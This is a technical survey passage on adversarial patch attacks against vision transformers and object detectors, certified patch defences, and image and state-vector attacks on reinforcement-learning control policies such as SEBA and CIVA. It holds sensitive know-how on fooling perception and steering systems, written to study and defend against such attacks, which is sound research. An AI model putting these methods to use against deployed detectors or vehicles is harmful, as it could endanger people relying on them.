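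Extra computation could also explain part of the gain. The LSTM adds parameters and the finer grid increases the computation the ResNet needs, although additional queries add little because the ResNet runs only once. To isolate the effect of attention, an experimenter could repeat the adversarial training with the same LSTM and grid but replace every attention map with a uniform average.

Extra queries can also help S3TA only up to a point, however much computation is added, because it reads the same stored image at every step, which the attacker has already altered everywhere.

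## Patch attacks that target attention

An adversarial patch alters only one region of an image, unlike faint noise, which alters every part and so can't be avoided by shifting attention. A network could defeat a patch by giving that region no weight, which self-attention can do in principle. But an attacker can also design the patch to receive as much weight as possible.

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared how two attacks affect the attention maps of the transformer DeiT-S. PGD noise with a budget of 0.003 hardly changed the maps, even in deeper layers, while altering a single patch changed them considerably. Faint noise may therefore fool a transformer without testing how easily an attacker can manipulate its attention weights.

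### Damaged regions and adversarial patches

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared transformers and ResNets of similar size that they had trained with the same recipe. They altered some of the 196 squares that the transformer turns into tokens. In one test they damaged randomly chosen squares with natural corruptions such as noise and blur. In the other they replaced squares with patterns optimised to make the network misclassify that particular picture. The table gives the share of pictures that each network then misclassified, among those that both had classified correctly before:

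| Altered squares | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160, natural corruption | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

Attention maps suggest a common cause. When natural corruption covered the main object, the transformer gave the damaged squares less attention, while the ResNet's feature maps hardly changed. The transformer gave adversarial squares more attention. To compare the two networks on the same measure, Gu and colleagues located the pixel with the largest gradient. It lay inside the adversarial square in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet-50, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. The adversarial square attracts the transformer's attention, but the largest gradient was elsewhere in more than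 90% of cases.

Other architectures provide better evidence that attention is responsible. MLP-Mixer also cuts the picture into squares but has no attention, and a single adversarial square fooled it in 31.4% of cases, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin transformers, whose self-attention is local, were about as robust as convolutional networks. The weakness seems to come from global attention, not from the squares. But training details also matter. Adding group normalisation to a ResNet-18 that already used weight standardisation raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 51.3% to 71.1%.

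These patches depend on exact alignment with the transformer's grid. When Gu and colleagues moved a patch made for DeiT-tiny by 16 pixels, so that it covered the neighbouring square exactly, it still worked in about 29% of cases. When they moved it by one pixel, it worked in under 3%. Patches optimised for random, unaligned positions fooled DeiT-small in 47.9% of cases, compared with 61.5% for aligned patches. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that an attacker can rarely count on alignment in the physical world.

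Patches can work without exploiting the grid. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) used techniques developed for convolutional networks to make realistic patches against four transformers that detect whether a picture contains a person. Success rates ranged from 40% to 99.97%, with 65% for the recent DINOv3. All four models were base-sized and used 16-pixel squares, so differences in pre-training probably explain much of the range.

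### Drawing all queries to one key

Softmax allows one token to take 94% of the attention weight, but only if its key scores highly with the queries. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) optimised patches to produce such keys and concluded that dot-product attention is a major weakness.

A patch can affect a self-attention layer through its value vector or through the attention weights. To first order, a small change in the picture changes the output for token i by

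$$\Delta z_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta P_{ij}\,v_j$$

Lovisotto and colleagues measured ViTs and DeiTs and found that the gradient through the attention weights (the second sum) was typically at least 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. This fits the gradient masking expected from the softmax formula, which leads PGD to change the values much more than the weights.

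Their attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the problem by using the scores before the softmax. It adds this term to the usual loss on the label:

$$L_{kq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\bar q_j \cdot \bar k_{*}}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $k_*$ is the key of the token under the patch, and the bars mark queries and keys rescaled to an average length of 1. The attack maximises the term across all heads and layers, giving more weight to heads where the score is already high. A variant uses only the query of the class token, an extra token from which the network predicts the label.

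One key can attract most queries because queries and keys often form two separate clusters. Moving a single key towards the query cluster raises its score with nearly all the queries. Training also makes the attention layer amplify changes more. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest amplification by the combined query and key matrices was 0.8 before training and 61 afterwards. But amplification alone is a poor predictor of fragility, since DeiT-B had a value of 175 and was more robust than ViT-B.

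Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner, covering exactly one token. The patch takes up 0.5% of a picture 224 pixels wide and 0.17% of one 384 pixels wide. The table shows accuracy after 250 steps of PGD with momentum, with the class-token variant in the last column:

| Network | Unaltered | Loss on label only | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
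| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention term strengthened the attack on all four transformers in the table, as expected from the mathematics, but only slightly on the DeiTs. Part of the effect came from better optimisation. Without momentum, PGD on the label alone left ViT-B at 224 pixels with 13.5% accuracy. Adding momentum reduced this to 3.1%, and adding the attention term instead of momentum reduced it to 2.6%.

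ViT-B and DeiT-B have nearly the same architecture, yet at 384 pixels their accuracies under attack differ by almost 39 percentage points. Training therefore strongly affects whether a patch can exploit attention. The patch was always in a corner, which complicates the comparison with ResNet-50 because Gu and colleagues found that ResNets are most vulnerable to patches near the centre, while transformers are about equally vulnerable everywhere.

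### Hiding objects from a detector

Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked DETR, an object detector that passes features from a ResNet to a transformer. The attacker wanted DETR to label objects as background and so miss them. The patch was near the top left corner, and the scoring ignored detections that lay mostly under it. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing boxes around them, on 100 pictures from the COCO dataset:

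| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, finer grid | ResNet-101 | ResNet-101, finer grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| 64-pixel patch, loss on output only | 34.9 | 17.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| 64-pixel patch, attention term only | 29.5 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| 64-pixel patch, both | 21.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 48-pixel patch, both | 34.9 | 18.9 | 9.8 | 17.1 |

The larger patch covers less than 0.64% of the image and the smaller one less than 0.36%. On the ResNet-101 version of DETR, redirecting attention in the first transformer layer did as much damage as the combined attack, even though the attack's objective had no term for DETR's predictions. This is the strongest evidence that attention itself can be the weak point, since the patch stopped DETR from detecting objects far from it.

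The finer grid gives DETR at least 2,500 tokens instead of 625, which should make it harder for one token to dominate. The finer grid helped a little with ResNet-101 but made DETR much more vulnerable with ResNet-50, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to robustness when the features also change.

### Concentrated and scattered changes

Patch-Fool chooses the square that receives the most attention in the clean picture, then optimises its content to mislead the classifier and attract more attention. For ResNets, Fu and colleagues chose the square with the largest gradients instead. They also tested a version that alters a fixed number of pixels and spreads them over a chosen number of squares. Accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet pictures was:

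| Squares containing altered pixels | DeiT-S, 0.3% of pixels | ResNet-50, 0.3% | DeiT-S, 0.5% | ResNet-50, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8% | 30.7% | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 21.5% | 21.0% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 12.6% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| All 196 | 14.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The transformer is less robust than the ResNet when the altered pixels are concentrated in one square, but more robust when the same number are scattered over the image. When only 0.05% of pixels (about 25) were altered, the ResNet did worse than the transformer however they were distributed.

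The size of each change also matters. When Fu and colleagues limited changes within one square to 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At 128/255, ResNet-50 was more accurate, at 24.6% compared with 14.5% for DeiT-S. This could explain why transformers did well against faint noise in 2021 but badly against patches a year later.

However, Gu and colleagues found a transformer more vulnerable than a convolutional network even when pixel changes were limited to 8/255. A one-square patch within that limit fooled DeiT-tiny in 11.2% of cases and ResNet-18 in 2.9%. They trained both networks with the same recipe and averaged the results over all patch positions, whereas Fu and colleagues used publicly available networks and attacked the most influential squares. The point at which the ranking reverses may therefore depend on training as well as on the patch.

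### Certificates from hiding parts of the picture

Transformers also have an advantage against patches, because they can process a picture with most of its tokens missing. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses this ability to guarantee that, for some pictures, no patch of a given size can change the predicted label.

Their method shows the network one narrow column of the picture at a time and hides the rest. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 overlapping columns, each 19 pixels wide, which wrap around at the edge. The network classifies each column separately, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 columns, so it can change at most 50 votes.

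Suppose that "stop sign" gets 170 votes and "speed limit" gets 54. If the attacker switches 50 votes from the first label to the second, "stop sign" still wins by 120 to 104. If the original count is 150 to 74, the same attack makes it 100 to 124 and the label changes. A lead of more than 100 votes is therefore a certificate that a patch able to switch at most 50 votes can't change the label, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is.

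A column 19 pixels wide overlaps only two or three of the 14 columns of squares in a ViT. The ViT can drop the other tokens and process 28 to 42 instead of 196, while a ResNet must also process the hidden area. Salman and colleagues' ViT-S took 14 seconds to classify 1,024 pictures this way, compared with 149.5 seconds for ResNet-50. A larger ViT-B took 3.2 seconds when it used only every tenth column.

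*PatchCleanser* (2021) hides much less of the picture. It slides a mask over a set of positions chosen so that, wherever a patch of the assumed size is, at least one position covers it. A picture is certified if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains.

PatchCleanser uses pairs of masks because it does not know which mask covers the patch. If the first mask covers it, adding any second mask leaves the correct label unchanged. If the first mask misses it, the label may be wrong, but adding the mask that covers the patch restores the correct one. PatchCleanser can therefore keep a label only if no second mask changes it.

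PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but transformers have done best with it. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, compared three architectures, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, tested newer defences. The table combines their ImageNet results with those of Salman and colleagues, for a patch covering 2% of the picture:

| Defence | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy |
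|---|---|---|---|
| Column voting | ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| Column voting | ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| Column voting | ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| PatchCleanser | ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser | ResMLP, no attention | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| PatchCleanser | ViT-B | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | ViT | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | ViT | 81.3% | 39.5% |

CertMask itself reports 75.5%, but its voting rule does not seem to support that guarantee. It uses single masks, placed so that exactly six cover any patch. If the views disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does. The attacker controls all the views in which the patch remains visible, and there are far more than six of these. If a patch left one of them correct and gave the rest the same wrong label, the correct label would get seven votes and CertMask would return the wrong one.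 A certificate has to cover such a patch even if it is hard to construct.

MRCert has a lower score, but it can certify some pictures that already contain a patch. The correct label isn't available in deployment, so PatchCURE can only check whether the masked views agree with the full picture. A successful patch destroys that agreement, so PatchCURE cannot certify the label it recovers. MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks. With a 16-pixel patch, it recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet pictures, while PatchCURE did so for none.

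Networks without attention can also learn to tolerate hidden regions. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on masked pictures and raised its certified accuracy with PatchCleanser from 4.8% to 60.0%. The defence needed 666 passes through the network per picture. *PatchCURE* (2023), which was designed to reduce this computation, timed PatchCleanser with ViT-B at 3.8 CIFAR-10 pictures a second, compared with 188 for the undefended network.

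### Limiting the weight of one token

A defence that needs less computation is to keep any one token from dominating the attention. Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax, which lowered the success rate of their patches with little loss of ordinary accuracy. With T = 2, a token whose score is 8 higher than those of 195 others gets 22% of the weight instead of 94%. But the temperature doesn't cap the weight, because an attacker who can raise the lead to 16 gets it back to 94%.

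Limiting every attention score to between −1 and 1 would cap each of 196 tokens at about 3.7% of the weight, but the network would lose the ability to concentrate on one small object. Gu and colleagues optimised their patches only against the label, so a test of either defence should include an attack on the scores before the softmax.

Ordinary attention combines tokens with a weighted average, which one extreme value can pull arbitrarily far. *ProTransformer* (2024) replaces the average with an estimate that gives outliers less influence. Such an estimate can still fail if the patch already receives most of the attention weight. A weighted median, for example, ignores an extreme value that has 10% of the weight, but if the attacker's token has 94%, the median is the attacker's value.

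Several other methods spread attention more widely, but their tests provide little evidence about adversarial patches. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) trained tokens to attend to different regions and reduced errors on naturally corrupted images. *PatchGuard* (2025), a study of anomaly detection, found that images with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable to attack. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) deals with text models and weakens the tokens that receive the most attention.

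*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's statistics with those of clean pictures and applies random transformations to the most unusual tokens, instead of limiting all of them. Under a 40 by 40 patch, this defense raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 3.6% to 78.8%, close to its 80.5% on clean pictures. The researchers' adaptive attack, which made the patch statistically ordinary and resistant to the transformations, lowered accuracy by at most 15%, but it did not target the attention scores.

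The results need replication before anyone relies on them. One table lists an accuracy of 100.3%, and the figures for attacks with two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different attack with one patch.

Even without an attacker, vision transformers often send much of their attention to uninformative background squares, known as attention sinks (*Attention Sink in Transformers*, 2026). Register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture, can become the sinks instead. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) found that in a large DINOv2 model with four registers, the registers received nearly all the attention. Most of these sinks had small value vectors and so added little to the output. A high attention weight is therefore harmful only if the token's value vector is also large enough to affect the output.

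Registers might make it harder for a patch to take over attention, because the patch would need higher attention scores than the registers, but this is still a hypothesis. The closest test used noise over the whole image instead of a patch. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) found DINOv2 extremely vulnerable to such attacks and trained extra tokens to resist them, for models both with and without registers.

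### When selective weighting protects

Selective weighting protects a network when the attacker cannot influence which regions the network ignores. Natural corruption is not designed to attract attention, so a transformer can often ignore it. An attacker cannot influence the masks in a certified defence, because their positions are fixed before the picture arrives. But an attacker can target attention weights that are computed from the picture, particularly when every token can attend to the patch and nothing limits the patch's attention score.

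A certificate also holds only if the patch stays within the assumed size, which is harder to ensure when a car or robot moves. If the camera halves its distance to a sticker, a patch 32 pixels wide becomes 64 pixels wide and can touch 82 columns instead of 50. With two competing labels, the winner would then need at least 195 of the 224 votes for a certificate, up from 163.

The same counting works for continuous control if a median replaces the vote over labels. Suppose a network computes a steering angle from each of the 224 columns and the car uses the median. If a patch changes 50 of the angles, the median must still lie between the 62nd and 163rd smallest of the original angles. When those two angles are close together, no patch of that size can change the steering much in that frame. A wide gap between them makes the guarantee too weak to be useful, even if every attack tried so far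 has failed.

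## Simulated control tasks: image attacks against continuous policies

Attacks on trained policies began with video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked networks that play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders on a simulated Atari console. Each network received the last four frames as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images and picked one of a few joystick moves. FGSM needs a correct label, which a game frame does not have, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the network's preferred move was correct and changed the pixels to make that move less likely.

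In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. An ordinary image file cannot store a change that small, so this attacker has to alter the numbers inside the computer. Changing a few pixels by a large amount did even more damage. In one Pong frame, the best such change drew a false ball below the real one. Perturbations also transferred to policies trained from a different random start and, less reliably, with a different algorithm. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently found that very small perturbations easily fool such policies.

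An Atari policy is much like a classifier because it scores a short list of moves and plays the highest-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that a perturbation either changes the top-scoring move or has no effect. A defender can therefore treat the move chosen on the clean frame as the label and reuse defences developed for classifiers. Unlike a misclassification, a wrong move in Pong does no harm while the ball is at the far end of the table, but this doesn't protect the policy from an attacker who can alter every frame. Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, an ordinary Pong player's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

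### What to maximise when actions are real numbers

A walking robot's policy outputs several joint torques, and almost any perturbation changes them slightly. An attacker can still use PGD to follow gradients through the network, but has to decide what counts as a bad action.

One option is to move the action as far as possible from the clean one. For a policy that adds random noise with covariance Σ to its actions, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack solves

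$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

where π(s) is the average action. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to actions that the policy normally controls precisely. If steering varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and throttle with one of 0.5, a shift of 0.2 counts as 4 in steering but only 0.16 in throttle. The gradient is zero at the clean picture, where the distance has its minimum, so the search has to start from a slightly altered copy.

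The other option uses a critic, a network that estimates the return Q(s, a) after action a in state s:

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

The critic has to judge the action in the true state s, because the machine will carry it out there. Many training algorithms learn only V(s), the value of a state, and some attackers have searched for a false observation with a low V. Zhang and colleagues object that this is a different goal. A picture of a car about to hit a barrier has a low value, but a policy that sees it may just brake.

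Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, confirm that the objective matters. The policy receives joint angles and speeds instead of pictures, and earns a return of 4,620 without an attack. All three attacks had the same budget. Lowering V reduced the return to 4,589, and MAD reduced it to 4,469. Zhang and colleagues then trained their own critic by watching the policy act, and attacking through that critic reduced the return to 914.

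### SEBA and five tasks controlled from pixels

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of attacks on image-based continuous control. It covers five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a cheetah-like robot running, a two-legged robot walking, the same robot running, an arm reaching for a small target, and a one-legged hopper standing up. The attacked policies were convolutional networks without attention, trained with DrQ-SAC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that randomly alters its training images. Every attack had a budget of 8/255 on colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, and the results are averages over ten random seeds.

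SEBA is a black-box attack that uses the victim's actions and rewards but not its weights. It trains a "shadow" critic to estimate the return the victim will earn from attacked frames. A generator produces the perturbations, and a second network trains it to keep the attacked frames looking like ordinary ones. SEBA also trains a world model to predict future frames and rewards, so much of the training can take place in imagined episodes. Once trained, the generator needs a single pass per frame and no further queries to the victim.

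| Attack | Access | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Reacher Hard | Hopper Stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 859 | 944 | 718 | 870.9 | 850 |
| PGD | White-box | 151 | 343 | 118 | 232 | 1.9 |
| C&W | White-box | 183 | 439 | 134 | 332 | 8.2 |
| SimBA | Black-box | 52 | 69 | 33 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Square | Black-box | 183 | 752 | 258 | 870.7 | 652 |
| MAD | White-box | 29 | 150 | 39 | 26 | 1.3 |
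| SEBA | Black-box | 1.6 | 36 | 17 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

PGD, C&W, SimBA and Square all come from research on classifiers. C&W balances the size of the change against its effect, SimBA tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that help, and Square tries random square blocks. They also lower the return in these control tasks, but by very different amounts. PGD removes between 64% and 99.8% of the return. Square removes 79% on Cheetah Run but practically nothing on Reacher Hard, even though it is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Testing the reaching arm with Square alone would therefore have made its policy look robust.

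The attacks also differ in how many queries to the victim they need. SimBA needs 400 for every frame, which would be 12,000 a second with a camera running at thirty frames a second. Square needs 202 per frame, PGD 20 and MAD 11. SEBA needs none during the attack, but its training takes 160,000 steps in the real environment and 800,000 queries to the victim. Without the world model, SEBA did about as much damage but needed 800,000 environment steps.

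Huang, Jin and colleagues believe their work is the first on attacks against image-based reinforcement learning in continuous control, but elsewhere they limit the claim to black-box attacks. The narrower claim is safer because *Adversarial Driving* (2021) had already attacked networks that steer from camera images, though engineers often train such networks to copy human drivers instead of using reinforcement learning.

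### Why white-box attacks lost to black-box ones

SimBA did more damage than PGD on four of the five tasks, despite having no access to gradients. An attacker who knows the weights can also run SimBA, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best black-box one. PGD's weaker results are more plausibly due to a poor objective or weak tuning than to gradient masking, which is a concern whenever a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Masking is unlikely here because nothing in the victims was designed as a defence, and MAD, which also follows gradients, did far better than PGD. Huang, Jin and colleagues do not specify in their main text which loss PGD maximised, and the name "PGD" does not imply a particular loss for a policy without labels.

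Their Atari results also suggest weak tuning. Under MAD with the same budget of 8/255, a Pong player trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, scored 15. In the 2020 experiments, PGD reduced an ordinary DQN player's score to −21 with an eighth of that budget. Rainbow may simply be harder to attack, but the gap is large.

SEBA's lead over MAD looks like support for the prediction that attackers who plan for the total return do more damage. The other attacks in the study complicate this:

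| Attack | What it optimises | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Reacher Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | Change in the present action | 29 | 150 | 26 |
| Critic-based | Estimated return after the present action | 118 | 231 | 214 |
| PA-AD | Total return | 147 | 324 | 45 |
| Learned adversary | Total return | 272 | 631 | 593 |
| SEBA | Total return | 1.6 | 36 | 0.3 |

The learned adversary is optimal in theory, but it was the weakest of the five on images, even after four million training steps. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) had anticipated this problem in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. The adversary has to choose a value for each of the 21,168 pixels in these tasks, and trial and error works badly in so many dimensions.

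Their own attack, PA-AD, uses a learned "director" to decide in which direction to push the victim's action and a gradient-based "actor" to find the pixel changes that push it that way. The director only has to choose a few numbers per frame, since even the cheetah has just six motors. But Huang, Jin and colleagues describe PA-AD as choosing all the pixel changes through reinforcement learning, and they adapted it to use SEBA's generator. If their version works as described, it lacks the split between director and actor that was supposed to make PA-AD practical for images, and the results in the table understate the original attack. On Atari, PA-AD did more damage than SEBA in all three games they tested.

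One ablation helps explain why SEBA succeeds. Because the victim is a black box, the generator cannot follow a gradient through the victim's action and can only learn which images the shadow critic associates with low returns. Training the critic on clean images instead of attacked ones weakened the attack, raising the victim's return on Walker Walk from 36 to 118. The critic apparently needs training data on what happens after the victim has been misled.

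These comparisons also suffer from a floor effect. On Cheetah Run, MAD removes 96.6% of the return and SEBA 99.8%, but the robot has already failed at a 96.6% loss. Smaller budgets would separate the attacks better.

SEBA can also push a policy toward a particular action. Huang, Jin and colleagues chose one motor in each task and tried to keep its command within a band covering a tenth of its range. SEBA succeeded in 91% to 99% of cases and PGD in 37% to 77%. For a vehicle, such an attack could be more dangerous than a large random error, because errors in a constant direction add up. However, the experiment measured only whether the command fell within the band, not where the robot went.

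### Planning and memory in policies that read state vectors

Much of the evidence on continuous control involves no images. The policies read a state vector, a list of joint positions and speeds that the simulator supplies directly. The four robots in the next table have state vectors of 11 to 111 numbers. Attacks on these vectors test the policy but not vision, and a perturbation limit of 0.05 on a normalised joint angle cannot be compared with a limit of 0.05 on a pixel.

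With so few numbers to alter, planning has a clear advantage. Li, Lv and colleagues measured these returns for ordinary policies in 2025:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| MAD | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| Learned adversary | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

On Walker2d, MAD removes 3% of the return and PA-AD removes 93%, within the same budget. The negative returns mean that the attacker did more than stop the robot. The learned adversary introduced by Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the simulated ant and cheetah run backwards, while the strongest earlier attack only made them stop. The same two planning attacks did worse than MAD in SEBA's pixel tasks, probably because searching through pixels is difficult. Their failure there is weak evidence that image-based policies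 are safer.

Zhang and colleagues also used the learned adversary for defence. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the adversary for a while against the current policy, then trains the policy against the current adversary, and repeats. They compared it with SA-PPO, their 2020 method, which penalises changes in the action within the budget. Some of the policies had an LSTM as memory. For each method they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives its return under the strongest of six types of attack, with the clean return in brackets:

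| Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 636 (3,167) | 1,086 (4,472) | −872 (5,687) | −660 (7,117) |
| Ordinary, LSTM | 784 (3,060) | 1,259 (2,785) | −513 (5,696) | −886 (5,609) |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 (3,705) | 2,908 (4,487) | 2,511 (4,292) | 3,028 (3,632) |
| ATLA | 976 (2,559) | 2,213 (3,138) | 33 (4,894) | 2,170 (5,417) |
| ATLA, LSTM | 1,224 (3,487) | 3,219 (3,920) | 716 (5,612) | 2,485 (5,766) |
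| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 1,772 (3,291) | 3,239 (3,842) | 3,765 (5,359) | 4,806 (6,157) |

Adding memory, in the form of an LSTM, to the ordinary policy changes its return under attack only slightly, and lowers it on HalfCheetah. Adding an LSTM to ATLA raises the return under attack on all four robots, by between 248 and 1,006. The controller with memory that succeeded in the grid world had the advantage of being computed for that particular attacker. A neural network seems to learn to use its memory against an attacker only if it is attacked during training.

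The penalty and the learned adversary appear to correct different faults. The penalty makes the network's output less sensitive to small input changes, which matters most for the ant, whose state vector is the longest. The adversary exposes bad decisions that would remain even if the network were perfectly smooth. Combining the two worked best on every robot, but the resulting policies still lost 16% to 46% of their clean return. There is no comparable result for image-based policies.

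### One perturbation for every frame

An attack that computes a new perturbation for each frame has to do so as fast as the frames arrive. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021) avoided this constraint in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* by computing one universal perturbation in advance and adding it to every input the policy receives. They first tested three Atari games with three training algorithms each. At perturbation budgets of 0.004 and above, the better of their two new methods cut the return by more than half in all nine cases.

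Adding the stored pattern took about 0.03 milliseconds, compared with one or two milliseconds for FGSM. Both are fast enough for a game running at sixty frames a second. FGSM is also less practical because an Atari policy reads four frames at once. By the time the attacker has computed a perturbation for all four, the policy has already stored three of them, so the attacker would have to rewrite the policy's memory.

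Tekgul and colleagues then attacked Walker2d and a simulated humanoid, and concluded that the attacks behave similarly with discrete and continuous actions. But they attacked state-vector policies that Zhang and colleagues had published, so the experiment did not test attacks on images. The attacks also needed a budget of at least 0.2 to be effective, while Zhang and colleagues had cut Walker2d's return by 80% with a budget of 0.05. This is probably because all the attacks in the new experiment tried to lower V. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that a lower V does not necessarily lead to a worse action, and suggest targeting the action distribution instead.

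### CIVA and agents with a world model

A newer type of agent acts on past images as well as the current one. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and maintains a latent state, a running summary of what it has seen, from which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. A single false frame is therefore only part of the information behind each action. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a white-box attack designed for such agents.

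CIVA first runs PGD on 600 frames to find perturbations that lower the critic's value. Many of these perturbations resemble each other, so a standard matrix decomposition can reduce them to 32 basic patterns. During the attack, CIVA searches for the best mixture of these patterns rather than choosing 12,288 pixel values separately, and it lets the mixture change gradually from frame to frame.

Wang and colleagues compared CIVA with five other attacks at a budget of 24/255, three times SEBA's. The attacks began at step 200 of 1,000, and each result is an average over five episodes with different random seeds. "Shift in actions" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities with and without the perturbation, which is zero if they are identical:

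| Attack | Shift in actions, Walker Walk | Return, Walker Walk | Return lost | Return, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 952 | – | 21 |
| MAD | 0.75 | 935 | 1.8% | 7 |
| DAPGD | 0.78 | 773 | 18.8% | 19 |
| Universal perturbation | 1.00 | 731 | 23.2% | 18 |
| Illusory | 1.02 | 795 | 16.5% | 16 |
| CIVA | 1.13 | 704 | 26.1% | 3 |
| PA-AD | 1.35 | 787 | 17.4% | 17 |

DAPGD maximises a different distance between action distributions, and Illusory also tries to keep the attacked frames plausible. CIVA did the most damage on both tasks. Its lead over the universal perturbation on Walker Walk is only 27 points, which could be due to chance, given five episodes and no measure of spread. On a third task, the survival game Crafter, CIVA and the universal perturbation tied.

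DreamerV3 seems much harder to attack than the policies SEBA targeted. On Walker Walk, MAD with a budget of 8/255 cut the DrQ-SAC policy's reward from 944 to 150, but here, with three times the budget, it cut DreamerV3's only from 952 to 935. The attack's late start explains only a little of this difference. If the reward is spread evenly over the episode, about 760 points remained to be earned when the attack began, and CIVA removed about a third of them. Either a latent state that reduces the influence of false frames or a badly implemented MAD would explain the rest. In the published pseudocode, the search starts from the unaltered frame, where MAD's gradient is zero. The actual perturbations were not zero, so rounding errors or an undocumented random start must have moved the search away from that frame.

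The ablations also suggest that stronger attacks are possible. When Wang and colleagues let PGD change all the pixels freely, the loss of return on Walker Walk fell from 26.1% to 12.6%. A free search can reach every perturbation that CIVA's 32 patterns can produce, so eight steps of PGD per frame evidently missed much better solutions. The agent's resistance to ordinary PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness. CIVA itself lowers the value network's estimate for the perturbed image, an objective that Zhang and colleagues had criticised. This objective may work better here because the action and value networks share one latent state, but an attack using a critic that judged the action in the true state might do still more damage.

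An attack's consistency over time seems to matter on Walker Walk. The universal perturbation, which never changes, did more damage there than all four attacks that optimise each frame separately without CIVA's patterns. This fits with action errors accumulating through a feedback loop, but the study did not record the direction of those errors, so it can't confirm this. On Pong, where missing a single ball loses a point, the universal perturbation was one of the weakest attacks.

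### Which findings carry over from classifiers

Control policies in simulation are also vulnerable to image attacks. Perturbations that are hard to see can ruin a policy, they can transfer to policies the attacker has never seen, and one fixed pattern can work for thousands of frames. Strong tests are needed here too, because an attack with a weak objective or too few steps can make a fragile policy look safe.

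The ranking of attacks does not carry over reliably from one task to another. Square and PGD are standard tests for classifiers, but both were much weaker than MAD on the pixel tasks. MAD was nearly harmless on Walker2d, where planning attacks made the robot fall.

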